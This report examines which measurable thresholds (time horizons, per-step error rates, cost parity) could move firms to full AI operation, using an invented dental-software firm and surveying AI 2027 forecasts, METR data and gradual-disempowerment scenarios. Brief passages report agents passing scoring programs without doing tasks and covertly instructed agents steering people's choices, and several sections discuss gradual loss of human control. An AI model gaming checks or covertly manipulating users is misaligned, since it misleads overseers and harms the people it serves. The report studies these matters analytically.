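# Agent reliability and task-length thresholds as triggers for moving firms to full AI operation

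## What full AI operation of a firm means, and what could trigger it

A firm is under full AI operation when AI does its work and its day-to-day management, and any humans left are owners or board members. BCG's *Why CEOs Need to Prepare for AI-Only Rivals* (2025) describes something close to this, a company with no human employees, and adds that no true example existed yet. Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* uses nearly the same definition (all the workers and managers are AIs) and assumes that AI can already do almost anything a person can.

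An agent is an AI system that works through a job by itself, taking many actions with software tools. Handover here means the transfer of a task, a function or a whole firm from people to AI. Possible triggers for handover include the length of task that an AI can finish alone, its error rate over many steps, and its cost compared with human staff.

### A firm as tasks, handoffs and checks

The running example from here on is an invented firm of 20 people that sells appointment-booking software to dental practices. It has eight engineers, four people in support, three in sales, two in accounts and administration, and three managers, one of them the founder. Almost all of its work happens on computers, and BCG expects AI-only firms to appear first in industries of that kind. TheAgentCompany, a test for agents that *TheMCPCompany* (2025) describes and builds on, uses a similar firm. It simulates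 a small software company with a project tracker, code repository and chat system, and language models play the colleagues.

The firm's functions are engineering, support, sales, accounts and management, and each consists of tasks. Suppose a dentist reports that the calendar double-books patients. Someone in support reproduces the fault, an engineer writes a fix, a second engineer reviews it, a manager decides whether it goes out today, and support writes back to the dentist. Each of the four times the work changes hands is a handoff, and the second engineer's review is a check.

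A count of the tasks that AI can do leaves out how those tasks connect. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that can give any step to AI, provided that a person writes the request, checks the result and tries again if it is wrong. In one example, a step takes a person 8 units of time by hand. Prompting the AI and checking its output takes 6 units, and the AI succeeds 70% of the time, so an accepted result takes an average of 6 ÷ 0.7, or about 8.6 units. This is slower than doing the step by hand, so the firm does better to leave it to the person. If the AI instead does two such steps in a row before anyone checks, the chance that both are right drops to 49% (assuming failures are independent), but one round of prompting and checking covers both. The expected time is 6 ÷ 0.49, or about 12.2 units, compared with 16 by hand, so the firm does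 better to give both steps to the AI. The saving disappears if there is a step between them that AI does badly.

So the same AI, equally good at the same tasks, can be worth using in one firm and not in another that does them in a different order. Some evidence supports this. Demirer and colleagues matched records of AI use to the order of steps in real business processes and found that AI-executed steps were next to each other much more often than chance would explain.

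### Five stages

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) study how AI developers are passing their own research to AI. Their "handoff" is what this report calls a handover. They divide the research into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. Decisions include setting direction and authorising steps that are hard to reverse. The same division separates five stages of handover in an ordinary firm.

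| Stage | Who does the work | Who checks it | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI assistance | Staff, with help from AI | Staff | Human managers |
| Delegated tasks | AI does single tasks, staff the rest | Staff check each result | Human managers |
| Delegated functions under human review | AI does nearly all the work of a function | AI, with staff reviewing samples and exceptions | Human managers |
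| AI management under a human board | AI and some remaining employees | Mostly AI | AI day to day, the board on major questions |
| Full AI operation | AI | AI | AI, with humans at most as owners or board members |

In the dental-software firm, AI assistance means an engineer asks a chatbot about an error message and a salesperson has it tidy up an email. All 20 people still do their own jobs. With delegated tasks, the engineer gives an agent the double-booking fault, comes back to a proposed fix, and reads it before using it.

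Delegating a whole function to AI goes further than delegating its tasks one at a time, because AI also takes over the handoffs between them. If a firm delegates support, AI answers the tickets and decides which to answer first and when to involve an engineer. One of the four support staff might stay to review refunds, complaints and a sample of everything else.

Under AI management, AI assigns the work, sets prices and picks what to build next quarter. The founder has moved to the board, which approves the budget. A few employees remain, for example to visit large clients, and they take their assignments from AI. Under full AI operation, the firm has no human employees.

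A real firm would be at several stages at once, with support delegated and sales still at assistance, so it helps to rate tasks as well as firms. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a scale for tasks in AI research that runs from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works autonomously. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises and approves. Pistillo and colleagues report Anthropic's own figures on this scale, according to which its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and no measured part of the work ran fully autonomously. This places AI research and development at Anthropic, which makes the AI and has strong reasons to use it, somewhere between delegated tasks and delegated functions.

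In the later stages, job titles are a poor guide to who makes the decisions. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which researchers covertly told people's AI agents to favour a particular option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. A board that approves whatever the AI proposes has handed over the decision, even if the minutes record it as the board's own. An outsider would have trouble telling such a board from one that thinks for itself.

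A firm can be under full AI operation while a human owns every share. According to BCG, no jurisdiction recognised AI as a legal person in 2025, so a human founder had to sign the papers and carry the legal duties. American company law leaves a small gap for companies without owners. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) notes that the model Uniform Limited Liability Company Act lets a company with no members continue for 90 days, and that another statute allows 180 days or whatever period the company's operating agreement sets. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) considers AI systems that would pay for and extend their own operation with no human involvement, which goes beyond full AI operation.

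### Passing over, or starting without staff

An existing firm can move to full AI operation in stages, or someone can found a firm that never has any staff. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) illustrates the difference with a software business. An established business already has a product, customers, a queue of support tickets and a standard for judging answers, so AI starts saving staff time once it is connected and meets the standard. A founder who builds a new product with AI gets cheap code immediately, but may still lack proof of demand, approvals, customers and a way to reach them.

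Companies are trying to have AI run both existing businesses and new ones. *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026) reports that Skyfall AI, a start-up, plans to spend up to $1 million on a small software or e-commerce business and have its AI take over pricing, marketing, support, finance and operations as human involvement shrinks. Such a business comes with paying customers, and probably also with contracts, habits and a good deal of unwritten knowledge. Listen Labs' *Our intern built the first zero-person business* describes a new business, for which an agent ran 2,000 user interviews in two weeks and released a personal-styling app with hundreds of paying customers. "Zero-person" is an overstatement, because an intern gave the agent its goal and the company supplied the interviewing tool.

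BCG mentions a middle option, in which an existing firm sets up a separate business for the work best suited to agents and then expands it. The dental firm, for example, might sell to opticians through a subsidiary with no employees.

An existing firm compares AI with people who already know the job, but at a new or very small firm, the alternative may be that nobody does the job. One reader of the scenario *Looking back from 2041* commented that many small companies cannot afford a project manager and would make do with an automated one, even if a professional would be better.

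### Thresholds and the three candidates

A threshold is the level that a measured quantity must exceed before a handover saves money. Suppose an answer from the dental firm's support staff costs $6. An AI attempt costs $2.50, nearly all of it for the time of the person who checks it, and the firm repeats the attempt until an answer passes. An accepted answer then costs an average of $5 if half the attempts pass, which saves the firm money, but $6.25 if only 40% pass. The threshold is a pass rate of about 42%. An improvement from 20% to 40% would therefore not change the firm's decision, but a further improvement to 45% would.

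Task length is the candidate trigger that forecasters of AI progress use most readily. A task's length is the working time a skilled person would need, and an AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. If an agent can handle only an hour's work, someone has to split the engineers' week into hour-long pieces, write up each one and combine the results, whereas an agent that can handle a month's work needs only a goal and a deadline. On this view, task length determines how far up the firm work can be delegated. Task length is easily confused with how long a model keeps running. BCG reports that flagship models worked alone for just over an hour in May 2025 and for more than 30 hours by September, yet it credits Claude Opus 4, released that same May, with seven hours. Probably the one-hour figure counts human working time and the other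 two count the model's running time.

The error rate matters because long jobs have many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step spoils the job, it completes a 100-step job correctly about 37% of the time and a 500-step job less than 1% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes the 500-step job correctly about 61% of the time. The improvement would be hard to notice in a single step, but obvious to the dental firm's bookkeeper when closing the month-end accounts. Agents sometimes catch and repair their own mistakes, so these figures are only a starting point.

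Cost parity is the point where an accepted result costs the same from AI as from human staff, counting retries, review and the errors that review misses. It depends on the firm as well as the AI. A wrong answer about font sizes costs the dental firm almost nothing, but a lost patient record could drive the client away. BCG estimated in 2025 that the cost of using AI models was falling about tenfold a year. That would barely lower the total in the support example, because most of the $2.50 pays a human checker.

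These quantities are related, since an agent that makes fewer errors per step can finish longer tasks and needs fewer retries, which lowers its cost. But an agent might complete a month-long project and still cost more than the engineer, or cost very little and fail too often for its work to be worth checking.

None of this gives a date. *Looking back from 2041* puts the first corporations without human workers in 2032 but gives no measured level for that year, so an observer in 2031 would have nothing to compare a measurement with. Turning a threshold into a date requires the quantity's current value and growth rate. If growth is exponential, an error in the threshold level changes the date fairly little, though choosing the wrong quantity could cause a far larger error. Pistillo and colleagues put the doubling time of AI capabilities at roughly four months, and at that pace a threshold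 set four times too low makes the forecast only eight months too early.

A rising trend in AI capability doesn't show the level at which handing a firm over to AI becomes worthwhile. Epoch AI warns that forecasters tend to extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure, and that the tests behind time horizons leave out work such as coordinating five projects at once with no clear criterion of success. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 17,000 evaluations from workers, covering over 3,000 text-based work tasks, and found little evidence of "crashing waves", their term for abrupt surges in capability on small sets of tasks. But even if capability rises smoothly, the handover could be sudden, gradual or never happen, depending on where the thresholds lie.

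### Capability, adoption and the binding constraint

Capability is what an AI can do when given the access, information and instructions that the work requires. Adoption is what the firm must do to use that capability. The dental firm would have to open its accounts system to an agent, write down the rules that only the bookkeeper knows, and change people's roles. Kellogg Insight's *The 4 Stages of AI Adoption* (2026) lists lack of expertise, mistrust and inertia among the obstacles for smaller businesses, and places most of them at the lowest of four levels, where AI replaces manual tasks.

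Loosening the binding constraint would bring the handover forward, while loosening any other limit would not. Say a new feature takes the dental firm ten working days: six to write the code, three to review it and one to release it. If AI cuts the writing time to almost nothing, the feature takes four days, and an even faster coding model would not help. Review now takes up most of the remaining time, so halving it would save a day and a half out of four, rather than out of ten. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code. Pistillo and colleagues quote the company's estimate that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input.

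If humans still do the review because AI reviewers miss serious faults, slow review is a capability problem and the firm needs better AI. If AI reviewers are already good enough but managers will not rely on them, it is an adoption problem, and better AI may change very little. The question at each of the first four stages is therefore which quantity would move the dental-software firm to the next stage, and at what level.

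## What published handover stories make each stage depend on

Published accounts of AI taking over firms usually name a cause for each stage, such as better reliability or pressure from cheaper rivals, but rarely give the level at which that cause takes effect. Of six such accounts, only *AI 2027* and the forecasts behind it tie a stage to a measured level of capability, and they do so for the programmers of an AI company.

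### A history with dates but no levels

*Looking back from 2041* is an invented history that ends with a caveat that it is not a prediction. It begins in the mid-to-late 2020s, when AI becomes "reasonably reliable at many tasks" and workers start to consult it every day. Companies then record in detail what they want from each task, and managers rearrange work into forms that AI handles well. In the early to mid 2030s, specialised AI systems advise on which parts of a workflow to automate next. People monitor the automated parts closely until AI can do most of the monitoring too.

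The first firms without human workers are "mostly gimmicks", with human boards that come close to managing them. Over the next few years, many firms replace all their managers with AI but keep human employees for work that suits people. Companies whose bosses are slow to adopt AI are undercut by competitors, and many close in the mid and late 2030s. Cheap general-purpose robots then take over much of the remaining physical work. The last human posts are those reserved for people by law. In 2041, some jurisdictions still require human company officers, and all but two small countries require human directors.

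In these stories, the handover starts when AI becomes capable enough, and which firms survive it depends on price. Law affects only the last posts to be handed over, those of officers and directors, and it has little effect even there because they increasingly let AI do much or all of their work.

"Reasonably reliable" is vague. Agents that get 99% and 99.9% of their steps right might both qualify, even though they would perform very differently on long jobs. The price trigger is just as vague, because the story has slow adopters failing at some price gap but doesn't give its size. If a rival with no support staff undercut the dental-software firm by 5%, most practices would probably stay, because moving years of appointments to a new system is a nuisance, but many would leave if the rival charged half as much.

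The story's unsuccessful firms of 2032 are more informative, because AI can already do the work of a whole firm, though not well, several years before this becomes profitable. A reader of the scenario added that management consists of many tasks, which probably won't all become automatable at the same time. For example, keeping a project on schedule and choosing a strategy differ in how much training data exists and in how good an AI must be before anyone would use it. If so, AI would take over management tasks at different times, and a single date for AI management would mean little.

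### Patel's firms, after human-level AI

Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* assumes human-level AI from the start, so the capability thresholds are already in the past. Patel argues that firms made of such AIs would outgrow firms made of people. A firm could copy its best engineer, or a whole team that works well together, and spread the cost of training over thousands of copies. A central AI could absorb what every copy learns from customers and colleagues, whereas a human chief executive gets filtered reports. A successful firm could also copy itself whole, which human firms have never been able to do.

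Once human-level AI exists, the trigger in this essay is cost. Patel expects the price of filling a role to fall to the price of the computing power it uses, and expects firms to spend most on the roles with the most valuable decisions. In Patel's example, Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on an AI chief executive. The figure is only an illustration of scale, and no stage depends on it. The example does suggest that firm size matters, because a decision that raises profit by 1% is worth around a billion dollars at Google and perhaps a few thousand at the dental-software firm. Very expensive AI management would therefore pay for itself at large firms first.

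Patel was only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms would work, and the essay gives no dates. Its reasoning is relevant to how fast the last stages might go, but barely relevant to what would trigger the earlier ones.

### How the *AI 2027* forecast turns task length into a date

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a leading AI company handing its own research to AI. The authors tried to make the scenario concrete and quantitative. Agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, and in 2027 the company goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence. When they published, the authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later.

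The first milestone is the superhuman coder. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) say a company reaches it when 5% of its computing budget could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent completing the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The milestone therefore depends on speed and computing use as well as ability, and task length measures only ability. The definition covers carrying out experiments but not choosing them.

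The simpler of their two methods extends the trend in time horizons that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had reported in March 2025. If the doubling time is constant, the calculation is:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon)

Lifland and Jurkovic started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and used a median doubling time of 4.5 months. Their medians for the required horizon were far apart, at 10 years of human working time for Lifland and a month and a half for Jurkovic. At 2,000 hours to a work-year, 10 years is 80,000 times the starting level, or 16.3 doublings, which would take 73 months and end in spring 2031. A month and a half is 1,000 times the starting level, or ten doublings, which would end around December 2028. The forecast then adds about four months for reaching the required speed and cost, and subtracts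 about one because companies have better models in-house than they have released.

The 80-fold disagreement about the threshold thus moves the date by a little over two years. The assumption of a constant doubling time matters more. Both forecasters gave at least a 40% probability to a faster pattern, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Under that pattern, *n* doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. Lifland's 16.3 doublings then take 37 months instead of 73, and Jurkovic's ten take 29 instead of 45. Even an infinite number of doublings would take only 45 months, so it would hardly matter whether replacing an engineer requires a month-long horizon or a century-long one.

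These sums leave out AI speeding up its own development. With that effect included, Lifland's median from this method was August 2027. After criticism of the model, a revision in May 2025 moved the median to February 2029, mostly by better accounting for diminishing returns to research. Lifland and Jurkovic later found a programming error that had exaggerated the speed-up on the way to the milestone and shifted the median by about nine months.

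Their other method, on which Lifland put more weight, treats task length as one requirement among several. It starts when AI roughly matches the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks, and adds the time needed to close each gap between that test and the real job. Lifland's median estimates were 18 months for longer tasks, 3 for large codebases, 6 for working without ready-made tests or other feedback, about 3 for handling connected projects and specialised work, 7 for cost and speed, and 5.5 for unforeseen gaps. These sum to about 42 months, although medians of skewed estimates do not add up exactly, and task length accounts for less than half of that. Forecasters from FutureSearch expected AI to take 18 months to become able to work without feedback and 13 to reach the required task length.

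For the dental-software firm, this second list is more useful. A test can show whether an engineer's fix for the double-booking fault works, but there is no such test for the founder's decision to raise prices. An agent with a month-long horizon on well-specified code might still be some way from being able to manage the firm.

### How the forecast changed in 2026

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replaced its forecasting model in December 2025 and now uses a milestone called the Automated Coder. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. New models had kept to the faster recent trend in time horizons, and the two forecasters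 cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months.

Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon at 80% success from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. At a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months. The new threshold was a judgement, and no measurement showed that a one-year horizon is enough to replace a team of engineers.

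By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were dissatisfied with task length as a trigger. They wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added AI company revenue and coding uplift as bases for the forecast, and preferred uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up the engineers at an AI company. An uplift of 1 means no help. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift stood at 2, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028.

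The uplift level of 20 is easier to interpret than a time horizon, but the starting uplift is hard to pin down. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated their own at 4. The same calculation gives spring 2029 with a starting uplift of 1.2 and September 2027 with 4. After weighing all three methods, Kokotajlo gave a median of November 2027, Halstead January 2029 and Lifland January 2030.

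Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts again, this time by more. They all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The main reason for the revision was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

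The estimate has wide error bars, since METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. But several simpler extrapolations, including one from Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research AI does, also put the milestone between mid 2027 and mid 2028. In about a year and a half, METR's focus had moved from the length of task an AI can finish, to the speed of engineers who use it, to the speed of the whole research effort. Each measure is closer than the last to what a company would care about when deciding whether to keep its staff.

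Both newer milestones compare AI without people to people without AI, but real firms rarely have to choose between those. Suppose the dental-software firm's founder would pick AI if they had to choose between it and the eight engineers. The founder might still keep two of them, because AI with two engineers does better work than AI alone. Engineering passes fully to AI only when the last engineer adds less value than their salary, which could happen well after the Automated Coder arrives. The forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. They predict when AI will be capable of the work, and firms could take longer to adopt it.

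### Stories in which competition does the work

In Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), AI-run companies form a "production web" that trades within itself and eventually needs nothing from people. In one version, companies automate management first, once software that advises managers becomes good enough to run their staff directly. Companies that don't use it fall behind. One of the more automated companies then builds a tool for engineering, and within a few years software and robots replace all the workers at most companies in the web. A second version reverses the order, with engineering automated before management. In a third, banks automate to keep up with their clients, and countries with strict rules either relax them or lose importance.

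Critch varies the order to show that competitive pressure leads to the same outcome whichever job is automated first and whoever automates it. The order would still matter to the dental-software firm's founder, who could be replaced before or after the engineers. So far, automation is further along in engineering. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release, according to the AI Futures Project. This matches Critch's second version but is weak evidence for the argument, which is also compatible with the opposite result. Firms that refused to automate and kept their customers for years, even with cheaper AI-run rivals available, would be stronger evidence against the argument.

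In one of Critch's versions, five autonomous trading organisations are at work by day 30 and dozens by day 60, and by day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. The story's many figures show how fast events move, but none of them specifies how capable the software has to be at day 1.

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is about society, but the mechanism it describes also applies to firms. Machine learning is best at goals that people can measure over short periods, so AI pulls ahead of human judgement on those goals and the harder-to-measure ones suffer. The dental-software firm can count closed support tickets far more easily than it can tell whether dentists trust it. If it hands support to AI once AI closes more tickets per dollar, it may do so too early and not find out until contracts come up for renewal. Christiano expects this part of the failure to be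 gradual, perhaps without people ever agreeing that something has gone wrong.

The essay also describes a sudden breakdown, which becomes possible once society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. This threshold is about how much people depend on AI, which can keep growing even if AI stops improving. The dental-software firm with one support employee left could get through a week without AI, with difficulty, but after that person leaves it might not manage a day. A firm could check this by switching its agents off for an afternoon. Christiano doesn't put a number on the threshold for society, and an equivalent test seems hard to run.

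Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of the economy without any jump in AI capability. They give four causes. Firms that keep strict human oversight lose to firms that delegate to AI. AI can be copied and retrained far faster than people can learn. Employing people brings taxes and labour rules that mostly don't apply to AI. And once firms and workers expect AI to take over a task, they stop investing in the skills people need to do it.

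That last cause, which they call anticipatory disinvestment, lowers the threshold itself. Suppose the dental-software firm expects AI to do its accounts within five years, so it trains nobody to succeed its bookkeeper. When the bookkeeper retires, the human alternative is an expensive contractor who doesn't know the business. AI of a quality the firm would have rejected earlier may now be the better choice, and the firm's expectation has helped cause the handover.

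Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which the share of tasks that AI can't do falls to zero over a fixed period, whose length they assume. In the model, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, rising pay in the early stages wouldn't mean that human jobs are safe.

### Which stages have numbers

| Story | Stage | Stated trigger | Number, if any | Driving force |
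| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Looking back from 2041* | Everyday assistance | AI "reasonably reliable" at many tasks | Mid-to-late 2020s, no level | Capability |
| *Looking back from 2041* | Slow adopters close | Rivals' lower prices | Mid and late 2030s, no price gap | Competition |
| *Looking back from 2041* | Robots do most physical work | Cheap general-purpose robots | Late 2030s, no robot price | Cost |
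| *Looking back from 2041* | Last human officers and directors go | Changes in company law | Unfinished in 2041 | Law |
| *What fully automated firms will look like* | Full AI operation | Human-level AI, then cheap copies of it | None | Capability, then cost |
| Lifland and Jurkovic | Superhuman coder | Task length, speed and cost | 80% horizon of 10 years or 1.5 months; 30 times as many agents, each 30 times as fast | Capability and cost |
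| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Speed-up of human engineers | About 20-fold | Capability |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | AI's acceleration of its own development | 1.7-fold so far; milestone expected in 2027 | Capability |
| Critch | AI management and engineering, in either order | New planning software, then rivals' use of it | Day counts in the fast version, no level | Capability, then competition |
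| Christiano | Gradual loss of human control | AI beats human judgement on measurable goals | None | Capability and competition |
| Christiano | Sudden breakdown | No recovery from linked failures | None | Dependence on AI |
| Kulveit and colleagues | AI does most work and makes most decisions | AI is more competitive and less regulated | None | Competition, cost and law |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Firms stop training people | Expected automation | None | Expected capability |

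All three rows with a capability number describe AI laboratories and come from one group, the AI Futures Project, which set out to be quantitative. They are therefore weak evidence that authors generally give numbers for AI laboratories but not for ordinary firms. Patel's essay has no thresholds, although its main example is Google, which develops AI itself. The AI Futures Project has also tried a number for the whole economy. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) extrapolates the revenue of leading AI companies, then about $20 billion and growing roughly fourfold a year, until it reaches $100 trillion at the end of 2031 and makes up most of world output. The group concedes that there is "something silly" about this, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off.

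A better explanation is that numbers appear where someone has already built a test. Coding has automatically scored tasks and records of how long people took to do them. Even the work behind *AI 2027* has fewer numbers outside coding. It sets a required horizon for the superhuman coder, but for AI that can automate all white-collar work it gives a probability and a date, with no score that would show it had arrived. That later milestone covers sales, accounts and management at the dental-software firm.

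### Vague triggers and testable ones

*AI 2027* included numerical predictions, so people could check it against events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on its quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. Nobody could check "reasonably reliable" in this way, because whatever level of reliability AI had reached when firms adopted it would count as reasonable afterwards.

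The thresholds contributed little to that test. Lifland's 80% range for the horizon a superhuman coder needs ran from one month to 1,200 years, which at a constant doubling time of 4.5 months spreads the date over more than five years. A range that wide is about as vague as a verbal description. The scenario could still be graded because it also contained many smaller, dated predictions.

Stories without numbers can still be wrong about the order of events. *Looking back from 2041* would be wrong if countries let AI sit on boards before many firms had AI managers, or if the first firms without staff were very successful. Kulveit and colleagues say human labour has received around 60% of income in the United States for over a century, and they expect labour's share to fall towards zero as AI displaces workers. If AI came to do most of the work and the share stayed near 60%, their economic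 argument would be seriously weakened. Christiano's gradual decline is the hardest to test because people living through it would disagree about whether it was happening, although a firm could at least check whether closed tickets were rising while renewals fell.

Vagueness is reasonable in a warning that something could happen, because each extra detail gives the story another way to be wrong. Christiano remarks that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely". But readers who want to know when it will happen need more detail. A founder deciding whether to hire a ninth engineer can't use a trigger that can only be recognised in hindsight.

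Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment*, contain feedback that speeds the process up but none that slows it down. More numbers would not fix this. People who see the change coming may organise against it, and expectations alone could set off a social conflict before the technology arrives. The objection is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider resistance and argue that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, but they don't say what it would take for the resistance to win. The *AI 2027* forecasts set the matter aside by assuming no deliberate slowdown.

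Resistance would raise the threshold, while anticipatory disinvestment lowers it. If dental practices began to insist that a named person be accountable for their patients' data, the dental-software firm would have to keep at least one human in support. Handing support to AI would immediately cost more, even though AI's abilities hadn't changed.

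## Task length as the threshold

*AI 2027* takes its starting level and growth rate from METR's time horizons. A firm can use the same figures to assess whether AI could finish its longest jobs. But METR tests AI mostly on tidy software tasks, so the firm first has to work out how its own jobs differ.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people to complete. Its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes them as professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. Each gets a self-contained task with clear instructions, such as writing a function or training a classifier, and a program checks the result. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours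 make a two-hour task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR typically had about four attempts per task, and that for 29% of the tasks it had no valid human timing and used an expert's estimate instead.

An AI agent then attempts each of the same tasks six times. Agents sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, so METR's staff look for such runs and correct the scores.

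For each AI, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, *p*, to the length of the task, *t*:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable AI generally has a higher α, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At the 50% horizon the odds are even, so the left side is zero and *t* = 2^(α/β). At the 80% horizon the odds are 4 to 1, so this horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 2^(1.39/β).

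tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's original figures for OpenAI's GPT-5: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply a β of about 0.56, so doubling the length of a task cut GPT-5's odds of success by a little over 40%. The same curve would put its 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

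A model may succeed every time on some tasks at its 50% horizon and fail every time on others. In METR's data on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying failed attempts therefore helps a firm less than it would if every task had even odds. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, four attempts would produce at least one success 94% of the time. With METR's split, and even odds on each attempt at the mixed tasks, that figure falls to about 65%, and further attempts can't raise it above 67%.

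### From minutes to a work week

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., March 2025) reported the first results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, and the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Horizons at 80% success were roughly a fifth as long and grew at a similar pace.

In January 2026, METR expanded its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. The first four rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, and the last comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR published the first four before it corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026.

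| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55% between the two suites, although the model hadn't changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, while the estimate for models since 2024 was 89. A forecaster could therefore use the same results to support a doubling time of about three months or more than six.

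The suite was also running out of tasks that AI couldn't do. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. When a model solves nearly every task, the task length at which its estimated success rate falls to 50% lies beyond most of the data, and a few long tasks can change that estimate substantially. This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extends to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it posted a notice that the suite's measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

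METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal gives no interval for either figure and adds that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so a work week, or 40 hours, is a rough value. If 80% horizons are still about a fifth as long, the best models can finish a day's work four times out of five.

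A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is slower than METR's January figure for models since 2024 but faster than its figure for models since 2023. The update is therefore better evidence that the fast pace has continued than that it has increased. Even so, progress was faster than Cotra, an informed forecaster who now works at METR, had expected. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of passing 40 hours. By March, Cotra considered that forecast much too conservative.

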